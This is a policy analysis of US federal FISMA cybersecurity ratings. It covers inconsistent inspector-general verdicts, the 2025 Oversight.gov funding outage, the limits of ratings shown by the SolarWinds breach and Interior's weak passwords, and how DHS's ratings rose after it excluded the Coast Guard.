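GAO leaves the Defense Department out when it compares the ratings of large agencies, so its figures cover 23 agencies instead of 24. GAO omitted the department's own performance figures because they were not public, and its FISMA ratings because of concerns about "data sensitivity", which does not necessarily mean that the ratings are classified. The Pentagon's IG does publish some related work. For example, DoW OIG (2026), dated 29 June 2026, summarizes the lessons of the IG's earlier reports on vulnerabilities and patching. It is available on Oversight.gov, the shared website for IG reports.

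For its review of fiscal years 2020 to 2023, CIGIE obtained the CyberScope data for all 24 large agencies, including Defense, and for about 60 smaller ones, then removed the names. CIGIE's averages therefore include Defense's maturity levels, but outsiders cannot identify them. This approach works well for studying trends across the government, but it does not let Congress or the public hold a particular agency to account.

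CIGIE worked from CyberScope data partly because it found that not all IGs prepare a FISMA report and that the reports are not always public. The law requires a yearly evaluation and the submission of its results to OMB. An IG can submit them through CyberScope without writing a longer report, which leaves no report to post publicly. The number of smaller agencies whose IGs submitted metrics fell from 62 in 2021 to 60 in 2022, and CIGIE did not investigate why.

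### When Oversight.gov went offline

Even published reports can disappear. CIGIE runs Oversight.gov, which held more than 34,000 reports in October 2025, and hosts the websites of 28 IG offices. In late September 2025, OMB told CIGIE that it would withhold the council's money for the new fiscal year. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* quoted a letter in which CIGIE's acting chair said the money was available in an account with no expiry date. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* reported that an OMB spokesperson told reporters that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had sometimes lied to the public.

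CIGIE's funding ended at midnight on 1 October. Most of the sites it hosted were offline by the start of that working day, according to *The Administration’s Latest Attack on Oversight*, a commentary from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Government Executive found at least 15 of the 28 sites down, while MeriTalk reported the same outage notice on all 28.

The outage cut off access to some FISMA reports. Defense One (2025) lists the sites of the FTC and OPM IGs among those that went down. The OPM IG's auditors had issued their draft FISMA report less than three weeks earlier. The FTC report was unavailable on both the IG's own site and Oversight.gov, because both depended on CIGIE. IGs with separate websites could still publish. The Social Security Administration's IG dated its FISMA report 1 October, the day the other sites failed. OMB already had the maturity levels,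 so it lost no information.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the law on posting reports when she urged OMB to release the money. Researchers made their own backups. Brookings saved a copy of the website of the IG for tax administration, according to its *As oversight weakens, protecting IRS data is essential* (2025). OMB restored the funding in November, and by mid-2026 Oversight.gov was carrying new reports again.

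The episode showed how much public access to the ratings depends on OMB, which publishes the annual report collecting every agency's rating and controls the release of money for the main site that collects the IGs' own reports. If OMB delayed the report and withheld the money, readers would have to search for ratings agency by agency, and many of the agencies' IG sites would be offline too.

### Do published ratings help attackers?

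The secrecy rule is based on the assumption that some information would help an attacker. A list of unpatched machines clearly would, but it is less clear that a rating would. An official at HHS told GAO that a "not effective" rating might encourage attacks. HHS had an obvious interest in saying so, since fiscal year 2020, the year GAO was examining, was the first of its six failing years in a row. The official suggested a scale with more steps between "effective" and "not effective", and did not ask for the rating to be secret.

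In describing the official's concern, GAO mentions no attack that followed a rating, and the label seems unlikely to make much difference. IGs rated 16 of the 23 large civilian agencies not effective that year, so the label would hardly help an attacker choose among them. Someone who wants medical records has reason to attack HHS whatever its rating, and a capable attacker can probe an agency's systems directly for weaknesses. The label might draw in less skilled attackers who want an easy target, but they would need more than the label to get in.

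More detailed results could be more useful to an intruder. Someone who read about the logging failures that OPM's IG reported would learn that the agency might have trouble tracing a break-in. The results of EPA's email test reveal more, because they show how a particular control failed. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for descriptions of specific flaws that an agency has not yet fixed, and weakest for overall ratings and function levels.

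Metric levels fall between these, and IGs disagree about whether to publish them. FTC OIG withheld its whole appendix of metric answers, citing "sensitive security content", although the FTC had a good overall rating. The IGs for OPM and EPA published theirs, as did Treasury's IG for the Gulf Coast council. The council is even smaller than the FTC, which weakens any argument that a low grade would point too clearly to one of the FTC's six systems. Unless the FTC had some unusual risk, its OIG probably could have released the levels and withheld only the comments describing the FTC's weakness.

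Withholding grades can also weaken security, because outsiders cannot find mistakes in grades they cannot see. An alternative is to delay publication, which gives the agency time to fix a flaw before the public reads about it. EPA's report came out after a delay of almost a year, which would have protected the agency better if someone had confirmed the repairs before publication.

GAO has delayed publication and summarized its findings. In June 2018, it gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) a restricted report with 195 recommendations, 184 of them about technical flaws. That December, it published a version that described the kinds of flaws and CDC's progress in fixing them. CDC had not carried out all the recommendations when the public version appeared, but had done so by January 2021.

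## Can one agency's rating be compared with another's?

Ratings can be compared only roughly between agencies. For fiscal year 2020, the IGs of the Energy and Treasury departments gave their agencies identical marks, with level 4 for responding to incidents and level 3 for each of the other four functions then in use. Both IGs had the same instructions from OMB, but Energy's IG called its department's security program effective, while Treasury's IG called its department's program not effective.

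Both sets of ratings appear in GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022), a study of the 23 largest civilian agencies. GAO analyzed the IGs' reports and OMB's reports to Congress for fiscal years 2017 to 2020, and asked agencies and IGs to explain some of the ratings. It also interviewed officials at OMB, CIGIE, the 23 agencies and the Department of Defense. GAO concluded that the ratings were hard to compare because IGs working from the same guidance had determined them in different ways.

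### How the 2020 verdicts differed

OMB strongly encouraged IGs to call a program effective if at least three of its five functions reached level 4, and not effective otherwise. It let them depart from this rule but did not explain when they should. The table gives the levels for eight of the 23 agencies.

| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
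| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| EPA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| DHS | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |
| Justice, Labor and Interior (each) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| OPM | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |

The IGs for Energy and EPA rated their agencies effective. Justice, Labor and Interior did at least as well in every function, but their IGs rated them not effective. Only four of the 23 agencies met OMB's test that year, and their IGs rated all four effective. Energy, EPA and DHS did not meet it, but their IGs used their discretion to rate them effective too, which raised the total to seven.

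Nine of the 16 IGs who rated their agencies "not effective" explicitly cited OMB's test. GAO acknowledged that they might have reached the same verdict without it, but an agency's result still depended partly on whether its IG chose to apply the test.

The three IGs who departed from the test gave GAO different reasons. An official in the Energy IG's office said that the office considers all its work on the department, and that its other reviews that year had found no systemic problems. This is reasonable, since the metrics cover only part of what an IG knows. But it makes Energy's rating hard to compare with Treasury's, because an outsider cannot tell whether Treasury's IG had worse findings from other work or gave that work less weight.

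EPA's IG had concluded that level 3 was good enough for EPA, and an official added that the office had not tested for anything higher. The lack of testing is a poor reason for a favorable verdict, because auditors who have not looked for level 4 practices have no evidence either way about whether the agency has them.

The IG based its DHS verdict on three functions at level 4, although OMB published only two. An official told GAO that the IG had used levels calculated from the raw metric scores, whereas OMB had published the IG's final levels, which took risk into account. DHS therefore passed OMB's test on the raw scores but failed it on the final levels. The IG's choice is hard to understand, because the final levels reflected its own judgment about risk.

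DHS was also rated level 1 for its recover function because the job of managing its system recovery plans was vacant. Its ratings for the identify and detect functions had each risen from level 1 to level 4 in a year, after the IG stopped including the Coast Guard.

### EPA's rise to level 4

EPA's later ratings show that even one agency's results can be hard to compare over time. The EPA Office of Inspector General also rated the agency at level 3 for fiscal year 2019 (*EPA Needs to Improve Its Risk Management and Incident Response Information Security*, 2020).

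For 2020, EPA's auditors concentrated on metrics they considered high-risk, such as those rated below level 3 the year before and those that mattered most for controlling access during the pandemic. They could reuse the 2019 grade for other metrics if they knew of no changes or problems. They tested one system, which manages outside users' access to EPA applications, against the level 4 requirements. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Improve Processes for Updating Guidance, Monitoring Corrective Actions* (2021) nevertheless stated that EPA lacked measures of whether its policies worked. The lack of such measures is part of the standard definition of level 3. Since the auditors had mostly not tested for them, the statement was probably not a finding about EPA in particular, and the agency may have deserved a higher level.

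The same report also contains evidence against the favorable verdict. EPA officials had certified that they had carried out all three recommendations from the previous year's audit, but two were unfinished. EPA was also more than five years late in reviewing three security procedures from 2012.

FedScoop reported that EPA received level 3 again for fiscal year 2022, and the agency got the same rating for 2023. By 2023 the auditors were testing most metrics up to level 4, and from 2024 they tested all of them up to that level.

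| Fiscal year | Metrics tested up to level 4 | Metrics that reached level 4 | Overall level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 32 of 40 | 14 | 3 |
| 2024 | 37 of 37 | 30 | 4 |
| 2025 | 25 of 25 | 19 | 4 |

The share of EPA's metrics at level 4 rose from 35% in 2023 to 81% in 2024. More thorough testing could explain only part of this increase, because the 2023 share would have been 55% even if all eight metrics with limited testing that year had reached level 4. Changes to the supplemental metrics between the two years may explain some of the rest. EPA also fixed some weaknesses. By the 2025 audit, EPA OIG had confirmed that the agency had finished the remaining work from the 2023 audit on detecting unauthorized hardware, correcting insecure settings and keeping adequate logs.

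EPA's effective rating for 2023 is the hardest to defend. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop and Implement Information Technology Processes to Comply* (2024) gives EPA a core average of 2.97, with only 2.33 for the identify function and level 1 for supplier security. The IG still rated the program and all five functions effective. An IG who gives an effective rating below level 4 is supposed to justify it by the agency's risks. For each function, EPA's IG explained only how far the auditors had tested, which has no bearing on how much risk EPA could accept.

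EPA's verdict was "effective" in 2020, 2023 and 2025. The verdicts alone don't show that the agency rose a full level in that time and that its auditors began testing it much more thoroughly.

### One label for very different agencies

GAO's second criticism was that two verdicts are too few, even if every IG applies them the same way. In 2020, Justice needed only one more function at level 4 to meet OMB's test. OPM needed two more and was at level 1 for the identify function. Commerce was at level 2 in all five functions. All three received the same verdict, so a member of Congress who saw only the verdicts could not have known which agency most needed money or attention.

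Officials at CISA agreed that a rating of "effective" or "not effective" did not describe programs well, especially those rated "not effective". Readers who also have the function levels, which OMB published that year, can easily distinguish Justice from OPM. The label is more harmful when people see nothing else, or when someone reduces the results to a count such as "seven of 23".

Lowering the threshold for an effective rating would change the results without changing any agency's security. A technology official at the Labor Department, which would have benefited, suggested that level 3 should count as effective. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF) remarked that "consistently implemented", the name of level 3, sounds like a good result. If OMB's three-function test had used level 3 in 2020, 15 of the 23 agencies would have passed instead of four.

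Most of the IG officials who gave GAO their views opposed this. Those who preferred the existing threshold feared that agencies would lose the incentive to add the automation, monitoring and feedback that the higher levels require. But most were willing to have more than two verdicts, and some suggested that level 3 might count as "minimally effective" on a graduated scale. A graduated scale seems better than moving the threshold, because it would credit agencies such as Justice without implying that their work was finished.

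### The dispute over GAO's recommendations

GAO recommended that OMB explain when IGs should follow its method and when they should use another, and that it create a more precise scale for the overall verdict. OMB rejected both recommendations at first.

OMB argued that its guidance gave IGs a common foundation and left them free to adapt their reviews to each agency's mission, resources and problems. It thought that listing the circumstances that justify a departure would complicate the audits and might limit the IGs' independence. Officials on CIGIE's technology committee thought such a list would push evaluations back toward checking compliance and away from judging risk, which was the problem the maturity scale was meant to solve. They preferred that each agency work out the level it needs from its own risks, and that the IG take this into account.

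GAO replied that it wanted clearer instructions and had not asked OMB to restrict anyone's judgment. OMB's concern is still partly reasonable, since detailed rules from a White House office could give the President's staff more influence over IGs' ratings. But OMB could require a proper reason for each departure without deciding which reasons are good enough. EPA's 2023 explanation would not have met even that requirement. Agencies also have an interest in consistency. An official at the General Services Administration, which had one of the best ratings, warned that if IGs' work is uneven, agencies with weaker security could score higher than agencies with stronger security.

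In response to the second recommendation, OMB conceded that a five-point scale can seem too general but argued that more levels would not give a clearer picture. This partly missed GAO's point, because GAO did not object to the five maturity levels and wanted only a finer scale for the overall verdict.

OMB later changed its mind about the first recommendation. According to GAO's page tracking the two recommendations, OMB officials said in December 2023 that they agreed with it, and in March 2024 that they would clarify the guidance while preserving the IGs' discretion. OMB revised its instructions for 2025, but GAO found the revision insufficient because it still did not explain when IGs should use their own judgment. OMB has told GAO that it does not plan to act on the second recommendation. GAO lists both as open priority recommendations.

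### Large and small agencies

Differences in agency size also make ratings harder to compare. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) found that small agencies' programs were on average about 45 percent more effective than those of the 24 largest agencies, but it did not determine why.

The figure almost certainly means 45 percentage points, because CIGIE seems to use "percent" that way elsewhere. It also reported that the number of effective large agencies was about 4 percent higher in 2023 than in 2020. This can't be a relative increase, because fewer than 24 large agencies were effective, and adding even one would raise the number by more than 4 percent. But one agency out of 24 is about 4 percentage points. Since about 60% of all agencies were effective, a 45-point gap implies that a little under 30% of large agencies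 and a little over 70% of small ones were effective. The large-agency figure also fits GAO's count of seven out of 23 for 2020.

The gap in maturity levels was much smaller.

| Function | Average level, large agencies | Average level, small agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Protect | 3.07 | 3.34 |
| Detect | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Respond | 3.58 | 3.45 |
| Recover | 2.83 | 3.16 |

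Small agencies were ahead by only about a sixth of a level on average, and they were behind on responding to incidents. A small difference in levels can produce a large difference in verdicts if many agencies are close to the threshold. The IGs of small agencies probably also call a program effective below level 4 more often, as the evaluators of the Gulf Coast council did. CIGIE gives this as a legitimate use of discretion. A small agency with a narrow mission and simple systems might find that a higher level costs more than it is worth, while a large intelligence agency might require level 5. If this discretion explains much of the gap in verdicts, small agencies are not necessarily much better at security, because their IGs may have applied a lower standard.

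Another possible explanation, according to CIGIE, is that large agencies often consist of many bureaus and find it harder to apply a policy in all of them. Several agencies described such problems to GAO. An HHS official said some of the department's divisions were always short of money, which made it difficult to introduce a new security policy across the department. An official at the Department of Veterans Affairs pointed to its size, complicated mission and many locations.

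Strict requirements may add to the disadvantage of large agencies. A Social Security Administration official complained that a single employee who has not finished security training is enough to make the agency noncompliant. An agency with tens of thousands of employees will nearly always have one. The same problem arises with systems. Suppose each system has a 98% chance of meeting some requirement, independently of the others, and the auditors check every system and allow no exceptions. An agency with five systems would pass about 90% of the time, but an agency with 55 equally secure systems would pass only about a third of the time.

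Officials disagree about whether it is fair to hold every agency to the same standard. An Education Department official wanted the threshold for effectiveness to depend on an agency's size and complexity. An NSF official noted that small agencies answer the same questions as departments like DHS, and thought results would be easier to compare if the metrics focused on how well agencies manage security. Two IG offices replied that moving away from compliance would make comparison harder. The NSF official raised the problem even though NSF had the highest levels of all 23 agencies in 2020, including level 5 in two functions.

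An IG can reasonably judge a small agency's needs differently, because a break-in at a council with a few laptops would usually do less harm than one at HHS. The IG can allow for this in the verdict while holding every agency to the same definition of each level. The levels would then be the better basis for comparison, provided that auditors had tested each agency to the same extent. The verdict would show only whether the program is good enough for that particular agency.

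Agency size came up again in GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), where agencies and IGs asked for metrics that account for it. GAO recommended that OMB work with its partners to improve the metrics, and OMB neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

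## Does a high rating mean that an agency is hard to break into?

A high rating is some evidence of good defenses, but it does not show that an agency could withstand a skilled attacker. For fiscal year 2020, the IGs of the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security rated their departments' security programs effective. Russian intelligence broke into both departments, along with other agencies, in a campaign discovered in late 2020.

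The maturity scale mostly measures how well an agency manages security, rather than whether it can withstand an attack. Under NIST's definition, which CIGIE cites, a control is effective if the agency has set it up correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired result. Levels 2 and 3 concern policies and whether staff follow them. Level 4 adds measurement, but the general definition of that level sets no minimum for how good the results must be. An agency could find that its defenses perform poorly and still qualify for level 4 while it works to improve them. Level 5 does not require an agency to have withstood an attempted break-in either.

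Some metrics come closer than others to measuring how well an agency can resist attack. Several in the protect function cover particular defenses, such as strong login methods and encryption, and an agency that has these everywhere is harder to attack. Others assess how mature a process is, or whether the agency uses one document to guide another. Even a metric about a specific defense can produce a generous grade. EPA, for example, received a level 4 despite failing its email test.

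A highly rated agency can also be easy to break into because the rating reflects its usual practice. Attackers look for exceptions, and one forgotten server, which will hardly affect an average, may be enough to let them in.

### The paperwork criticism

Critics have long argued that FISMA rewards agencies for producing documents. One of the best known, Alan Paller, founder of the security training organization SANS Institute, argued in testimony to Congress after the 2002 act that agencies were spending money on compliance reports that they should have spent on fixing and monitoring their systems. He was criticizing the older, checklist-based scheme, and the maturity scale addresses part of his complaint, because an agency with only written policies now gets just level 2.

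GAO reported in January 2024 that 15 of 24 CIO offices and nine of 24 IGs wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance. Several IG officials said the evaluations should reflect how well an agency handles real security problems rather than its ability to create policies. Officials also said that when time is short at large agencies, evaluators concentrate on policies and procedures, do limited testing in each division, and ask some of the same large divisions for the same documents every year.

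The main reply to this criticism is that managed processes make defenses last. An agency that repaired every known flaw today would have new ones within weeks, as researchers found more bugs, staff changed jobs and offices bought equipment. Defenses weaken unless someone keeps an inventory, sets deadlines and checks that people meet them. On this view, a maturity rating indicates whether an agency is likely to stay strong, whereas a break-in test shows its strength on the day of the test.

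The IGs' explanations for poor security fit this reply. Of the 24 IGs that GAO surveyed, 21 said weak management accountability had contributed to ineffective programs at their agencies. Fewer blamed a shortage of resources (19) or problems recruiting and keeping staff (14). Officials at all 24 agencies told GAO for its 2022 report that FISMA had improved their programs, 14 to a great extent and ten to a moderate extent.

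Neither survey is strong evidence. The officials who said that FISMA had improved their programs ran those programs themselves, and evaluators who spend months asking about management will tend to find management problems. But even without the surveys, the argument about decay is a persuasive reason to think that a large organization needs good processes to stay secure. Good processes may not be enough, though, because an agency can carefully maintain a weak defense.

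### What the raters and the rated told GAO

For the 2024 report, GAO also asked whether the metrics measure effectiveness accurately. Officials in 12 of 24 CIO offices and 10 of 23 IG offices believed that the metrics do not always do this. The 24th IG office, at the General Services Administration (GSA), said it could not answer because a contractor conducts its evaluation. GSA had the highest ratings of the 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal year 2022, with level 5 in four functions and level 4 in the fifth.

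These answers don't show that the IGs and CIO offices reject the ratings. "Not always" is a mild criticism that would apply to most measures, and more than half of the IGs did not make it. When GAO asked about individual metrics, it asked each group only about its own. CIO offices judged the figures that they report themselves, so their doubts may have little to do with the IGs' ratings. The IGs' answer is more relevant, and over 40% of them had doubts about the questions on which they base their ratings.

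One CIO office gave GAO an example of how a security figure can mislead. Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth is made up of 100,000 devices that store sensitive data unencrypted. The CIO metric counts systems that encrypt, so the agency would accurately report 90%, even though fewer than one in 10,000 of its machines encrypts its data. Someone who stole one of the 100,000 devices could probably read what was on it.

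### How often anyone tries to break in

A red-team test, in which authorized testers imitate a real adversary, is a more direct way to find out whether defenses work. For fiscal year 2022, 13 of the 23 large civilian agencies reported having a red team, and agencies had tested 318 of their 6,218 systems (5%) this way. Automated checks of whether controls worked covered 20% of systems. But senior officials had formally authorized 95% of systems to operate, which means they had accepted the risk of running them.

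The 5% figure probably slightly understates the extent of the testing. Red-team exercises are expensive, so it is reasonable to reserve them for important systems, and testers who get into one system often try to move to others. But the figure counts only the exercises, not their results, so an agency would report the same number whether or not its red team broke in.

The agencies also had little guidance on how much testing was enough. Fifteen of the 24 CIO offices told GAO that the metrics on this kind of testing had no specific targets. One office said the metrics showed only what was or was not happening, not what good performance would look like.

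### Ratings that predict ratings

CIGIE used logistic regression on the ratings for fiscal years 2020 to 2022 to estimate how a program's chance of being rated effective by its IG changed with the maturity levels of the five functions. It found that a program was 3.32 times more likely to be rated effective if its protect function was one level higher. In 2021 and 2022 the detect function also had a significant effect, with a figure of 3.49.

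Logistic regression normally gives a ratio of odds, and CIGIE's "times more likely" must mean that, since a 50% chance of a good verdict cannot become 3.32 times as large. One more level in the protect function would multiply a program's odds of a good verdict by 3.32, raising a 50% chance to about 77% and a 30% chance to about 59%.

The same IG assigns the function levels and the overall verdict, and OMB's guidance encourages IGs to base the verdict on the levels. The two would therefore be closely related even if neither had any connection with real security, so CIGIE's finding is not evidence that higher levels make agencies safer. CIGIE's analysis also contains no data on breaches, so its result would have been the same whether or not the agencies with good ratings had been breached.

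The regression is more useful for showing which functions separated effective programs from the rest. Incident response did not stand out, perhaps because agencies tend to do well on it whether or not their IG rates them effective. In 2022, for instance, the Department of Veterans Affairs was at level 4 for incident response and level 2 for everything else, and its IG rated it not effective.

### The SolarWinds compromise

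The SolarWinds case allows a rough comparison between ratings and real break-ins. Many federal agencies monitored their networks with Orion, software made by the company SolarWinds. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into SolarWinds' network, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in Orion updates, which customers then installed. The campaign was discovered after FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, and the government ordered agencies to act in December.

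A White House official said in February 2021 that hackers had compromised nine federal agencies, but she did not name them. The Washington Post reported that it had confirmed the names with US officials (reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, 2021). CRN's *U.S. Plans Russian Sanctions For SolarWinds Breach* gives the full list. Two of the nine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), belong to larger departments, so the table uses the departments' ratings. All the ratings come from GAO and are for fiscal year 2020, which ended about ten weeks before the emergency order.

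| Affected agency | Protect | Detect | Average of five functions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Not effective |
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | Effective |
| Homeland Security | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | Effective |
| Justice | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | Not effective |
| State | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | Not effective |
| Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | Not effective |
| Health and Human Services (NIH) | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | Not effective |
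| Transportation (FAA) | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Not effective |
| NASA | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | Not effective |

The breached agencies' ratings for detecting intrusions ranged from level 1 at State to level 4 at Homeland Security, with NASA, Commerce and Transportation all at level 2. Fortune (2021) reported that the intruders reached the email of senior Homeland Security officials, despite that agency's high rating.

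Agencies with good ratings did slightly better as a group. The hackers compromised two of the seven large civilian agencies rated effective (29%) and seven of the 16 rated not effective (44%). The nine victims averaged 2.7 across the five functions, while the other 14 agencies averaged 3.1. But these differences could easily be due to chance. If ratings were unrelated to break-ins, nine agencies picked at random from the 23 would include two or fewer rated effective about 42% of the time.

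A larger sample of the same kind would not help much, because the attackers chose their victims. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 of its customers received a compromised update, but GAO reported that the attackers went after a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. The State Department and the Treasury would interest a foreign intelligence service whatever their ratings. The Education Department was at level 2 in three functions and is not on the list, possibly because it had little that the Russians wanted.

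The attack also came through a trusted supplier, and the ratings barely covered supply-chain risk at the time. The metrics for fiscal year 2020 had no section on it. IGs began grading it in 2021, but the grades did not count toward the verdict until 2022. GAO reported in 2020 that none of the 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for reducing supply-chain risk, so even the best-rated agencies had gaps. Good patching may have made matters worse in this case, since agencies that installed updates promptly would have received the malicious code sooner.

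The list of victims may be incomplete. The FAA told reporters in mid-February 2021 that the hack had not affected it, but a former official said the agency had struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software. Transportation was at level 2 for the identify function, which includes keeping inventories, so here the rating reflected a real weakness. GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. SC Media reported that more than a year after the discovery, the government still could not say for certain that the intruders were out of every network that had downloaded the update. Agencies that keep poor records are the most likely to have missed a break-in, so the comparison may understate the advantage of a good rating.

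Later incidents don't settle the question either. GAO described major or noteworthy incidents in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 at seven large civilian agencies: Agriculture, Education, Treasury, Justice, Energy, State and Commerce. IGs had rated two of the seven (29%), Education and Justice, effective for 2022, which is close to the 35% rated effective among all 23 agencies. The incidents also varied widely. Agriculture exposed employees' personal data through a failure in its own procedures, while hackers from China reached email at State and Commerce through a flaw in Microsoft's service.

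### Interior's passwords

The accounting firm KPMG rated the Interior Department's cybersecurity program not effective for fiscal year 2022. But GAO's table of that year's ratings lists the department at level 4 for the protect function, which includes controlling who can log in.

In January 2023, Interior's IG office reported that, in its own test, it had recovered the passwords of 18,174 of the department's 85,944 active accounts, or 21%. These included 288 accounts with elevated privileges and 362 belonging to senior government employees. The most common password, used on 478 accounts, was "Password-1234", which met the department's complexity rules. The office also found that Interior had not consistently required a second proof of identity, such as a card or code, on 89% of its most valuable systems.

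Interior's password rule shows how an agency can manage a weak defense well. Staff who chose "Password-1234" were following the written policy, so an evaluator who checked only whether the policy existed and whether people obeyed it would have found nothing wrong.

The IG's staff collected the passwords in fiscal year 2021, when Interior was at level 3 for the protect function, which makes the contrast with level 4 less stark. The department may have improved its defenses by the time KPMG gave it level 4. KPMG made 60 recommendations for 2021 and only 24 for 2022, according to DOI OIG. But KPMG also had far fewer metrics to assess in 2022, and so perhaps fewer chances to find fault.

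KPMG's evaluation for 2022 did find problems with logins. DOI OIG's public summary, *Independent Auditors’ Performance Audit Report on the U.S. Department of the Interior*, lists identity and access management among eight areas that needed improvement. The overall verdict and the recommendations were therefore consistent with the password test, and only the function level suggested better security. The summary omits the function levels, so it would not have misled readers, but they would have learned little about how serious the login problem was.

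To use the weaknesses found in the password test, an attacker would first have had to steal the department's stored passwords, which it keeps in scrambled form. The test did not measure how hard that would be. It shows that one layer of Interior's defenses was weak, but gives little evidence about the others.

### What a proper study would need

GAO's and CIGIE's reviews of the ratings were not designed to test whether agencies with higher ratings suffer fewer or less serious break-ins. A study could compare each agency's ratings with its break-ins over the following year or two, but a trustworthy measure of those break-ins would be hard to find.

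The number of incidents an agency reports is a poor measure of how hard it is to break into, because an agency that improves its detection will find more of them. Suppose one agency suffers 20 intrusions and notices five, while another suffers ten and notices nine. The second is harder to break into and better at catching intruders, but it would report almost twice as many incidents. Someone who compared only the reported numbers might conclude that better security leads to more break-ins.

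The federal totals have other problems. Agencies reported 35,277 incidents in fiscal year 2017 and 30,659 in 2022, but these include lost equipment and employees' misuse of systems as well as attacks by outsiders. The largest category in 2022 was "other/unknown". GAO found in an earlier review that the Defense Department had failed to record how the incident came about in 68% of its reports. A lost phone also counts the same as the theft of personnel records from OPM in 2015. From fiscal year 2017 to 2022, the number of large civilian agencies rated effective varied between five and eight, with no visible relation to the number of incidents.

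Counting only major incidents would reduce these problems but leave very few cases, since civilian agencies had just three in fiscal year 2022. If 40% of agencies with poor ratings and 20% of those with good ratings suffered a serious break-in over some period, researchers would need about 80 agencies in each group to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference. IGs submitted ratings for only 84 agencies in total in 2023. Combining several years would add less information than it seems to, because an agency's results in one year are closely related to its results in the next.

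Red-team tests would be a better measure. One team could attack a random selection of agencies under the same rules, without knowing their ratings, and record how far it got and how long each agency took to notice. The results would not depend on agencies detecting their own break-ins or on which agencies real attackers prefer. Researchers would still have to allow for size, since a large department offers more ways in. They should compare the results with the levels for individual metrics as well as the verdicts, because strong login controls might predict resistance much better than a written risk strategy.

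The government already has much of what such a study would need. OMB and DHS have the metric levels for each agency, CISA receives the incident reports, and more than half of the large civilian agencies have red teams. Outside researchers could not do the study alone because much of this information is not public.

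## How can a rating rise without better security?

A rating can rise because the evaluators leave out a weak part of the agency, because the agency works hardest on whatever they will grade, or because the rules change. All of these have happened under FISMA, but no agency is known to have deceived its IG to get a higher rating.

Gaming means raising a score without the improvement it is meant to measure. Honest people can produce the same result as cheats, so evidence of intent matters. The most serious cases are documented manipulation, where a source shows that someone misreported or hid something to improve the score. Predictable responses to incentives are milder, because people may concentrate in good faith on what earns marks. Sometimes a score rises only as a side effect of the rules, without anyone trying to raise it.

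### Homeland Security without the Coast Guard

The clearest case is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose ratings fell sharply in fiscal year 2019 and recovered a year later. The levels below come from DHS OIG's *Evaluation of DHS’ Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2019* (2020) and *Evaluation of DHS’ Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2020* (2021). OMB published a lower level, 3, for the protect function in 2020.

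| Function | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Protect | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Detect | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Respond | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Recover | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Coast Guard included | Yes | Yes | No |

The Coast Guard is a military service within DHS, and some of its networks connect to the Defense Department's. In June 2019, the DHS chief information officer allowed it to send its security reports to the Defense Department instead of DHS. After that, DHS no longer received all of the Coast Guard's monthly figures, such as those on its systems and unrepaired weaknesses. The Coast Guard also did not take part in a program that automatically monitors civilian agencies' networks.

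The CIO, who left in November 2019, said that the Coast Guard depended on Defense networks and that its monitoring tools were incompatible with those of DHS. The federal government's chief information security officer had informally agreed that the Coast Guard should not have to report twice. But the CIO had not consulted the department's senior leaders or the relevant committees of Congress. DHS OIG considered the decision contrary to FISMA's reporting requirements and to agreements DHS leaders signed in 2016 and 2017.

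DHS OIG lowered its ratings of three functions from level 4 to level 1 for 2019, mainly because DHS leaders could no longer see the risks across the department. In May 2020, DHS formally accepted the risk of letting the Coast Guard defend its systems under the Defense Department's direction. DHS OIG then left the Coast Guard out of its 2020 evaluation, and the identify and detect functions went back to level 4. GAO attributed the higher ratings to this exclusion, which meant that problems with the Coast Guard's reporting no longer counted.

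In both years, the department's security probably changed much less than its maturity levels. DHS OIG gave the respond function level 1 in 2019 because the Coast Guard had not reported its security incidents to DHS since 2012. That was also true in 2018, when the function received level 4, so at least part of the fall, like the recovery, did not reflect a change in security.

DHS had more systems running without current authorization even as its rating for the identify function rose from level 1 to level 4. DHS OIG counted 24 unclassified systems without a senior official's current authorization in 2018, 81 in 2019 and 75 in 2020. The 2020 count has no figure for one component, which must be the Coast Guard, although the table identifies components only by letter. Excluding that component from all three years gives 18, 60 and 75. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), only 29%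 of ordinary systems had an authorization, against a target of 95%. Yet DHS OIG justified level 4 by concluding that DHS was managing its risks through the authorization process.

DHS OIG also made the 2020 rating contingent on work DHS had not finished, which was to revise its policies to reflect the new arrangement and notify OMB and Congress in writing. These steps would clarify who was responsible for the Coast Guard's security, but would not improve that security.

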